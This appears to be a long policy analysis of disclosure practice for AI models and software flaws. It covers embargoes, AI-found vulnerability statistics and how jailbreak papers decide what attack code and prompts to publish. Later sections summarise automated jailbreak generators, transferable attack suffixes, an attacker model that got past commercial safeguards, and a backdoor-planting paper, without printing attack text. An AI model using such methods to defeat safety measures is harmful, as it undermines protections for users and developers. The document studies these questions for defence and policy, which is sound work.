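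A single figure for U hides differences between attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated adversaries, who can steal a model or use a foreign equivalent, from opportunists, who mostly can't. For each of these groups and for defenders, the expected capability that release adds after t years is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which its members would find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, release therefore adds about 39% of the model's usefulness for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunists. Withholding the model would delay defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it would also keep the model from opportunists. Commey adds a separate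 term for losses that arise because nobody can recall released copies.

Giving defenders the AI model first might avoid this trade-off. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a race in which an attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a better AI model at the same time, the defender still has more steps to complete. Early access gives defenders a lead in capability, which in the paper's model matters more than the level of capability the two sides share. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model.

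The head start helps defenders only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average to deploy, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. If both times follow the exponential distribution that Commey assumes, a three-month window gives a representative defender about a 35% chance of finishing in time. A one-year window raises this to about 64%, and longer windows cannot raise it above 68%.

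### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which somebody points out the importance of information that is already public. An attacker has many options to search through, and a warning about the most effective one shortens the search.

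The template for a universal jailbreak is a data hazard, and the class of method is an idea hazard. Publicity about an old jailbreak can be an attention hazard, so U can be above zero even when the material is already online. But secrecy can draw attention too, as it did when the memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it didn't exist, because information is so beneficial that people may still be producing and sharing too little of it.

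### The unilateralist's curse

Several teams often hold the same artifact, and any one of them can release it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this leads to too many releases even if every team wants only the common good. Each team estimates the value of releasing, some overestimate it, and the most optimistic team decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm.

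If N teams decide independently and each has a probability p of releasing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten teams at 10% each, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each team becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. Teams can do this by sharing their information and reasoning, although sharing a dangerous finding may itself be the disclosure they are trying to avoid. A team can also lower its estimate of a release's value by supposing that everyone else had good reason to decide against it. Alternatively, teams can accept a majority vote or the rules of an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year produced guidelines.

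The 65% figure depends heavily on the teams deciding independently. If all ten reason identically, so that either all release or none does, the chance of a release is 10%. If one team is committed to openness and the other nine would never release, the average is still 10% per team, but a release is certain. Real teams also react to each other, since there is little point in holding back something a rival has just published.

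The same formula applies to excessive caution. If ten reviewers can each veto a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a beneficial one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the same unilateralist's curse.

They also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more generally. The Ellsberg case suggests that a vote among insiders is a poor test when disclosure would embarrass them. Conformity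 is therefore a better rule for independent teams that hold a dangerous tool than for companies deciding whether to reveal faults in their own products.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a team should not count the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same work, and should instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. This stops ten teams from each using the other nine as an excuse to publish. The rule is sensible for a conference or a professional body, but a single team following it would overestimate what it can achieve by waiting if a rival has already set a release date.

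### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a procedure for estimating how much open weights help attackers, based on the marginal risk they pose compared with closed models and older technology. The table applies this procedure to spear phishing, which uses scam emails tailored to the recipient.

| Step | Question | Spear phishing |
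|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who attacks, and how? | Low-skilled scammers use an open-weight model to write personal emails |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models? | Losses from scams written by people or with other tools |
| Existing defences | What already stops attacks? | Email filters and protections in operating systems |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | Extra victims, beyond those that scammers would reach by hand or with a closed model |
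| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Better filters, including ones that use AI |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Whether writing was ever the expensive part, and whether filters keep up |

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing with language models. The study described the threat clearly but did not analyse whether open models help scammers get past existing defences. Cheap, convincing emails do not necessarily produce more victims, because a filter can block a message whether a person or a model wrote it. The risk from open models also needs to be compared with the risk from closed ones. A hosted model may write a scam email without detecting the misuse, because the email can look like ordinary business correspondence.

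Of the seven studies they assessed, each on a different kind of misuse, only the one on child sexual abuse material completed every step. In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where open models had already caused clear harm. They judged it low for automated detection of software flaws, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The thousands of serious flaws found by Mythos Preview are a good reason to redo that second estimate.

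The procedure also depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different ones. If each developer compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, nobody counts how small increases in risk accumulate. Twenty releases that each add 5% to the existing risk would raise it to about 2.7 times its starting level. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore says that developers or regulators need to set a tolerable level of risk before they measure marginal risk against it.

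Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### The case for openness

Secrecy tends not to last, as the LLaMA leak and the copies of GPT-2 showed. The most capable attackers may soon have what a developer is withholding, while defenders the developer hasn't told cannot prepare for it. A policy that looks cautious may therefore leave a small hospital less protected against a foreign intelligence service.

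Outsiders also find faults that developers miss or would rather not publicise. With the weights, they can check a developer's claims, study the model's internals and test it with the same tools an attacker would use. Researchers have used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones, exposing weaknesses in both. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, but open copies let others repeat an experiment years later.

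Concentrating access creates its own dangers. The developer of a closed model alone decides, for everyone who relies on it, what the model may do. Products that depend on the same model share its failures. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that affected a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. Secrecy can also benefit the people who maintain it. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power, and Partnership on AI describes how a company could use "responsible publication" as a cover for protecting its intellectual property.

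These benefits belong in G and B, but a reviewer can easily leave them out because they are spread across many people and hard to measure. They aren't guaranteed, since some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and people may not scrutinise a model even when they can. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* takes the opposite view of the security balance, arguing that open-weight models favour attackers because they have weaker protections and nobody can recall them.

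### A flaw that can be fixed and one that cannot

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in widely used web server software. The maintainers can patch it, and outsiders can check that the patch works. Because others may find the bug too, the maintainers need a deadline for fixing it. Sharing the details with only a few favoured companies would leave everyone else exposed. All three arguments for openness therefore support publication after a short delay. But attackers can locate the bug by comparing the patched and unpatched software, and Landolt and colleagues report that the time this takes has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Because the patch itself reveals much about the bug, people who install it late are at risk even if the researcher publishes nothing.

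Suppose the researcher has a cheap new method for cloning voices. This method won't stay secret either, but no patch will arrive before it gets out. People need to know that a familiar voice no longer proves who is calling, and companies need to confirm payments in another way. The researcher can tell them this without publishing the code. People who build detectors may need the code, but they can get it through gated access. The arguments for openness therefore support a prompt public warning much more strongly than releasing the tool. That changes if attackers already have equally good tools, because withholding the code would then mostly hinder honest researchers.

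Many cases lie between these two, including the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back, where a remedy exists but spreads slowly.

### What the models cannot show without measurements

Commey used a model with 13 inputs to compare four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy was best under some combination of input values, and how often each was best depended strongly on the range of values Commey allowed. Supporters of secrecy and supporters of openness could therefore both use the model correctly and get the answer they wanted.

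Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders early access was best throughout the range they tested. But they estimated how much AI helps each side by polling a panel of language models, so the result depends on those estimates and doesn't measure how real attackers and defenders perform.

A developer would need to know how soon others would rediscover a finding, how much access adds to an attacker's abilities (the uplift), how quickly defenders deploy fixes and how much legitimate work the safeguards obstruct. Records of software flaws offer some evidence on rediscovery, and controlled trials can measure uplift. The damage from a catastrophe that has never happened is much harder to estimate. When H is very large, even a small error in U can reverse the decision.

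## Statistics on the disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Software flaws provide the best test of some of these guesses because people have kept records of them for decades. The records show when someone reported a flaw, when the vendor fixed it and, less reliably, when attacks began.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In November 1988 the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws, passed them privately to vendors and published advisories once fixes existed. Critics complained that vendors who faced no publicity had no reason to hurry. From 1993 many of these critics practised *full disclosure* on the mailing list Bugtraq, publishing every detail of a flaw immediately. Vendors replied that this helped criminals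 exploit the flaws. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two positions.

The usual steps are:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or maintainers. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page requires the affected versions, a description, the conditions under which the flaw appears and a *reproducer*, meaning code or instructions that trigger it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report. If it doesn't answer, or if many vendors share the flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in.
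3. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, often with the finder's help.
5. The embargo, which began with the report, continues while companies that package the software for others prepare their updates.
6. Vendor and finder publish together, usually with an identifier from the public CVE catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

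The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories, but it doesn't set a deadline for disclosure. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after a vulnerability is reported to the vendor, and Google's Project Zero team after 90 days, the most common period. The Linux kernel's security team counts from when a fix exists, and will withhold the fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

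### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of a deadline for publishing a vulnerability. A vendor that releases a patch at time τ pays a development cost C(τ), which falls as τ increases. Users lose L(τ, T) to attacks, where T is the date on which a coordinator will publish the vulnerability. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of those losses, for instance through lost sales. In simplified form, the vendor minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T), whereas the best outcome for society minimises C(τ) + L(τ, T), so the vendor typically patches too late. An earlier T increases the losses from each day without a patch, which pushes the vendor to finish sooner. The best deadline is therefore shorter than the one the vendor would choose. Allowing more time also does not always lead to a better patch.

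In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to test whether disclosure makes vendors patch faster. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor with an unpatched flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any given day, that increase would cut the median wait from about 69 days to about 27. Disclosure dates were not random, so some of the effect may come from finders publishing flaws that vendors were about to patch anyway. The result held in a second dataset, and it is the best evidence that a credible deadline changes vendors' behaviour.

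Publication informs attackers too. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files on 11 million computers for early uses of flaws that later became public. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy had failed the first victims, but it had kept the flaws away from most criminals. (These were flaws that attackers had already found, so the 312 days say nothing about how long an ordinary flaw stays unused.)

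Releasing a patch quickly helps only the people who install it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, cites a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. In one study, automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

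An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and the two best-known estimates of how often someone else does are far apart. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the vendor, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws per year.

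Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many people were searching for flaws at once, often for bounties, and counted any second report. The owners of RAND's collection had reason to keep flaws that were hard to find. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so their figures would leave out a rival who found the same flaw and kept quiet. The higher estimate is a better guide to browser bugs, and the lower one to obscure flaws in a spy agency's stockpile.

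If r is the yearly chance of rediscovery and the risk is constant over time, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw during a d-day embargo is 1 − (1 − r)^(d/365). The last row of the table uses an invented rate to show what would happen if AI made rediscovery routine.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | 7 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 2% | 4% |
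| 90% | 4% | 25% | 43% |

At 15% a year, a 90-day embargo carries a 4% risk and looks worthwhile. At 90% a year, the embargo would have to end after about a week to keep the risk that low.

Assuming a constant risk of rediscovery makes embargoes look safer than they are. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android flaws were found again within 90 days, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. Rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report, perhaps because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same code. For Android, the actual risk over 90 days was about five times what the constant-risk formula gives at 15% a year.

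### What changed when AI began finding flaws

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in 2026. The 2026 figure certainly undercounts the flaws found by AI, because most records name no tool. Severe flaws at least ten years old, including some in code that people had examined for years, surfaced 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

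Vendors' response times changed little from 2016 to 2026. In a sample of 1,417 advisories, the yearly median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days. The advisories all come from one coordinator, the Zero Day Initiative, which is run by the security company Trend Micro and gives vendors a 120-day deadline. They cover only flaws that vendors fixed, and none credits an AI system. They therefore show that the surge had not yet slowed the handling of other reports. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, past the deadline, but it is based on only 28 cases and could be noise.

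The median time also stayed just under a 120-day limit for a decade, which suggests that vendors use the time they get. Google's Chrome team was faster, fixing outside reports in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days.

The picture is much worse for maintainers who receive reports in bulk. Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that led to a fix:

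| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI finder | A few selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | A few selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
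| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The comparison is rough because the programmes' reports differ in severity and quality, and the newest reports have had the least time to be fixed. The backlog is not unique to AI, since it also affects OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, older automated testing systems that don't rely on language models. But the figures partly show how many flaws defenders fixed before rivals caught up with Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted. By early November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had been out since August, and in Anthropic's test it produced complete attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

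Attacks have not sped up to match. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Among flaws added within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026. The security firm Mandiant reported that the time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, but that was before language models were finding real flaws. For 2025 it estimated minus 7 days, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average.

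Laboratory results look more alarming, since Mythos Preview could turn a public browser patch into an attack within hours. Lbath and colleagues cannot tell whether defenders have kept up with the extra flaws, or whether attackers are not yet using such tools widely or in ways that the catalogues record. Because the second explanation is possible, the flat line offers little reassurance.

### The argument over embargoes

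By April 2026, maintainers had begun to doubt the embargo. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a thread on a security mailing list, described open-source projects with a 90-day limit whose private process was "bursting at the seams". The volume of reports was causing accidental leaks, and developers were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Stanley suggested that if others could easily find the same flaws with the same tools, the projects might as well publish reports on arrival and let the whole community help.

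Dahlman (2026) replied that ending embargoes would not reduce maintainers' workload, because they would face more emergencies and get less done. He also asked how the finder had used AI. Almost anyone could find a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer, but they might not be able to find one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing.

The Linux kernel developers had the same argument in May. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that a bug somebody finds with fairly standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed, citing a run of duplicate reports that he blamed on AI companies feeding users' results back into their models. That explanation is doubtful, since Stanley's colleagues estimate that new data takes around six months to reach a model, longer than any of these embargoes. Similar tools run on the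 same code would produce duplicates without any leak. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that publishing draws attention to a flaw that few people had noticed, which is Bostrom's attention hazard.

Torvalds's side won, and under the new Linux kernel rules, anyone who finds a bug with AI help is to treat it as public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* dates the rules to version 7.1. The stated reason is that several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters must still keep the reproducer private and give it to maintainers only on request.

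About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August, researchers found flaws in it that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security firm Calif reported the first flaw on August 11, and another firm, Wiz, followed on August 24. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause and sent further ways to attack it on September 18. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

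The embargo held for about ten weeks, until the CVE identifiers leaked on October 20. PHP's maintainers then brought the release forward a day, and Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard shipped the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive said attacks had already begun, while the PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral breach and said it had found no working public exploit. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) records that Amazon later traced an attempted attack to October 17.

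Maintainers used the weeks of the embargo to repair every supported version of PHP, and the earliest known attack came only four days before the fix. Publishing in August would have left most of the web exposed with no patch, which supports the use of embargoes. But Chainguard's engineers found the same bugs overnight with a frontier model after one researcher mentioned only that a PHP bug was coming. This weakens the case for embargoes, and also for the kernel's compromise of publishing bug reports without a reproducer, since those reports contain far more information than that hint did.

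Embargoes still make sense for a flaw like PHP's, where a fix takes weeks and announcing the flaw early would endanger millions of sites. They should last only as long as the repair requires, and few people should know about the flaw during that time. For minor bugs that any cheap model can find, secrecy takes maintainers more effort than it is worth.

### OpenAI's policy for other people's software

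AI developers are now among the largest finders of software flaws, so their disclosure rules matter. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff or systems find in outside software. A security engineer must review every report from an automated system, and a second engineer reviews reports from human finders. Reports typically include the affected versions and, where possible, a way to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI sends them privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent.

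OpenAI's policy sets no publication deadline. The company may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the vendor is unreachable or fails to act, or if the law requires it. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether.

Leaving out the deadline removes the pressure that Arora and colleagues found effective. That is a mistake when the recipient is a large company with staff to spare. It is more defensible when the recipients are volunteers, who cannot work faster just because a deadline is near. A company that sent them thousands of reports with deadlines could force them to neglect everything else. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, after the PHP release, OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for AI-found flaws, under which maintainers decide who learns of them first.

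### How far the analogy extends to AI models

A jailbreak resembles a software flaw in that the finder can report it privately, show how to reproduce it and set a date for publication, provided the developer has a channel for receiving reports. Later steps, such as fixing the problem, are less similar. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that training data shapes a model's behaviour, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct.

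Repairs are therefore slow and partial. In a competition to protect image classifiers against subtly altered pictures, the winner's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. OpenAI left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Defending against one kind of attack can also make another easier. Developers of hosted models now have quicker remedies, such as adding a filter. But a filter that stops one wording of a jailbreak may miss the next, so an embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone might never end.

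Lohn and Hoffman conclude that finders should inform users as well as vendors, and should emphasize ways to reduce the risk more than patches. Someone who learns that their phone's face recognition is easy to fool can switch it off even if the manufacturer has no fix. This advice has held up well, but their recommendation to publish more working demonstrations has not. They argued that attacks on machine learning were brittle and of little practical use, which was reasonable for painted patterns meant to hide a missile launcher from a camera, but not for chatbot jailbreaks, which are text that anyone can paste.

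They also expected many flaws to be specific to one user's customised system. Jailbreaks, however, often work on many systems. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes attack text developed on open-weight models that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Someone who finds such an attack has to notify several competing companies, none of which can repair the others' models, and the PHP case shows how hard it is to keep a secret among that many parties.

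## What researchers publish and what they withhold: studies of papers

University and independent researchers find many of the attacks on AI models, and most want to publish. A detailed paper lets others check the result and earns its authors credit, but an attacker can also use it as instructions. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference rules are the closest the field has to a common policy on what to leave out.

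### What conferences require

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, and it set up an ethics review for papers that raised concerns. The next year the programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced the statement with a checklist. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The impact discussion now counts towards the page limit, so it takes space from results, although the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

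NeurIPS adopted its code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Under the code, anyone releasing a high-risk model should add safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. But authors should also release enough information, such as code or weights, for outsiders to scrutinise and reproduce the work. The code doesn't rank these duties, so researchers writing a jailbreak paper have to decide which comes first. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) added penalties for breaking the code, including revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions.

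The NeurIPS checklist has a "Safeguards" item, where authors report whether they have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters, and tells anyone releasing scraped data to describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and can add a short justification.

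NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist, but answering "no" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS recognises that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks only for a "best faith effort", so an author can answer "yes" to the safeguards question because of a filter that nobody has tried to bypass.

ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one but has no separate item on safeguards. It asks whether authors discussed the risks of their work, including malicious use, and suggests gated release or publishing defences alongside attacks. Authors must also state the licence and intended use of any artifact they create. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) answered "yes" to the question about risks, and their explanation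 begins with a content warning. The warning prepares readers for offensive text but does not limit who can use that text.

In 2024 the leading computer security conferences only recommended that papers discuss ethics where it was relevant. USENIX Security made this discussion compulsory for 2025 and published its own guidelines (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, 2025). Open-science policies also encourage security researchers to share code and data, so their papers now often have one appendix about what they release and another about what they withhold.

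University ethics boards rarely fill the gaps in these rules, because they review research on human subjects and jailbreak studies usually have none. *ADVERSA*, for instance, had no ethics review, on the grounds that it tested only commercial AI services.

### How authors answer the safeguards question

Some papers that answer "N/A" give a good reason. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) explains that the team released no models, scraped data or generated material, only a method of analysis, some templates and references to test items that were already public. Others give no reason. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), a paper about a defence, has "N/A" as both the answer and the justification.

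*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) is more troubling because it presents an attack and its code was to be released. The answer is still "N/A" because the team used public data and released no model. "N/A" on this item is supposed to mean that the paper poses no such risks. The answer fits the question's wording, which concerns models and data, but a program that writes jailbreaks can also be misused.

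The papers that answer "yes" describe quite different precautions:

- *JailBound* (2026) comes with code and overall results, but without the generated prompts, the records of attacks or the trained models.
- *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a way to plant hidden behaviour in an image-processing model that appears only after somebody fine-tunes it. The team released the code but none of the altered models.
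- *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) makes an existing kind of attack faster to run. It proposes a gated release for researchers only, without harmful datasets or ready-made malicious scripts.

*JailBound* and the persona paper both involve releasing attack code, but one has "yes" and the other "N/A", so counting the answers would be a poor measure of how careful authors are. NeurIPS accepts "no" with a justification, but that answer is unattractive because the author would have to admit to releasing something dangerous without protection, whereas "N/A" only requires the author to believe that there is no danger.

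### Counting what papers report

Reading the papers themselves gives better evidence. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and other language software, published from 2019 to 2024. They searched the field's main archive for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", then coded each paper by hand. For each question, they read the sections most likely to contain an answer and searched the rest of the text for related words before recording a "no".

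Of the 80 papers reviewed, 41 contained no discussion of ethics. Misuse came up in 37%, most often in papers on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Some researchers who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse their work, but one team warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it.

No paper in the sample reported telling a vendor about a flaw before publication. This is partly because the researchers often attacked a model they had trained themselves or an old one such as Google's BERT. But papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention it either. Some authors may have contacted the company without writing about it. As a good example from outside their sample, Lent and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who reported an attack to OpenAI in 2024 and published after the company had responded and reduced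 the risk.

Thirty-six percent of the papers had no usable code, because the link was missing or broken or the repository was empty. Lent and colleagues count this as a failing, since defenders must rebuild the attack before they can test against it. A conference reviewer might consider it a safeguard. The study's classification doesn't separate authors who withheld code on purpose from those who just never posted it, so it can't settle which view is right in a given case.

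The 80 papers are a respectable sample, roughly a third of the security papers at the field's main conferences. However, the search terms did not include "jailbreak", and much of the sample predates the wide use of chatbots. Lent and colleagues also left out preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. Preprints include many attack papers, and the team expected practice to be worse among them. Conference penalties have limited effect on preprints because revoking a publication does not remove the copy already online.

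Sri Ramulu and colleagues did a similar count for computer security as a whole, covering all 1,154 papers from the four leading conferences of 2024. Of these, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, though many were proofs or designs for new systems, with no particular flaw to report. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Researchers evidently write about ethics when a board or a reviewer expects them to.

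Of the 1,154 security papers, 257 (22%) mentioned disclosure, a much higher share than among the language papers. The gap is too large to be chance, although security researchers also more often find flaws in specific products with an obvious owner. They have had decades to build the habit of disclosing, and companies reward disclosure with bug bounties and public credit.

Only 159 papers, about 14%, weighed the harms of the research against its benefits. Yet most of the 24 security researchers the same team interviewed thought about ethics this way. One said it could be unethical to refuse to do a little harm for a great deal of good. The interviewees wanted research to be ethical but differed in the values they applied and the decisions they reached. The team recruited them through its professional network, and they had agreed to talk about ethics, so researchers in general probably give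 the subject less thought. The count of published papers is biased the other way, because it leaves out studies abandoned as too dangerous.

Written rules may also change behavior less than intended. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite a study by McNamara and colleagues, which found that the codes of ethics of two large computing associations had no significant effect on professionals' decisions. A checklist at least makes authors write an answer that reviewers can see, but the examples from NeurIPS suggest that many authors treat it as a formality.

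### When to tell the vendor

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected company 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For an open-weight model, they suggest alerting its developer or the site that hosts it. They acknowledge that this doesn't scale well. A team can test an attack on 30 models overnight, but it has to write to 30 organisations one at a time. (What a company does with such a report is a separate problem.)

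Reporting a flaw to the company before submitting the paper also spares reviewers a dilemma that Lent and colleagues take from earlier work by Kohno and colleagues. A researcher at a software company receives an anonymous paper to review and finds that it reveals a serious flaw in her employer's product. If she tells her employer, she makes users safer but breaks the authors' confidence. The NeurIPS rules forbid reviewers to share or use anything in a submission, so she has to keep quiet. Users then stay exposed during the months of review, unless the authors have already reported the flaw.

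### Where jailbreak papers draw the line

Jailbreak studies from 2026 range from disclosing almost nothing to publishing everything. The MLCommons benchmark is at the cautious end, and Maple and colleagues want developers to learn the general mechanism behind a failure but not the test prompts.

*ADVERSA* used a language model fine-tuned to write attacks, and got past the safeguards of three commercial models in 4 of 15 conversations. The exact prompts are available only by request, because the author judged that publishing them would help attackers more than research. But the public release includes the attacker model, and anyone with enough computing power can use it to write new prompts, so the restriction mainly stops people who can't run the model.

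Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, built a program that generates jailbreak templates, scores the results and uses the best templates to produce better ones. They published the program but shared the database of successful templates only with the affected model providers, because they judged the templates too effective to release publicly. They based this decision on an analysis of harms and benefits that followed USENIX Security's ethics policy, and they acknowledged that attackers could still adapt the general ideas.

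*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with code and prompt templates, in line with the open-science policy of another security conference, ACM CCS. The repository has a decryption password, which is printed in the paper's appendix. The password may keep out automated crawlers, but anyone who reads the paper can find it.

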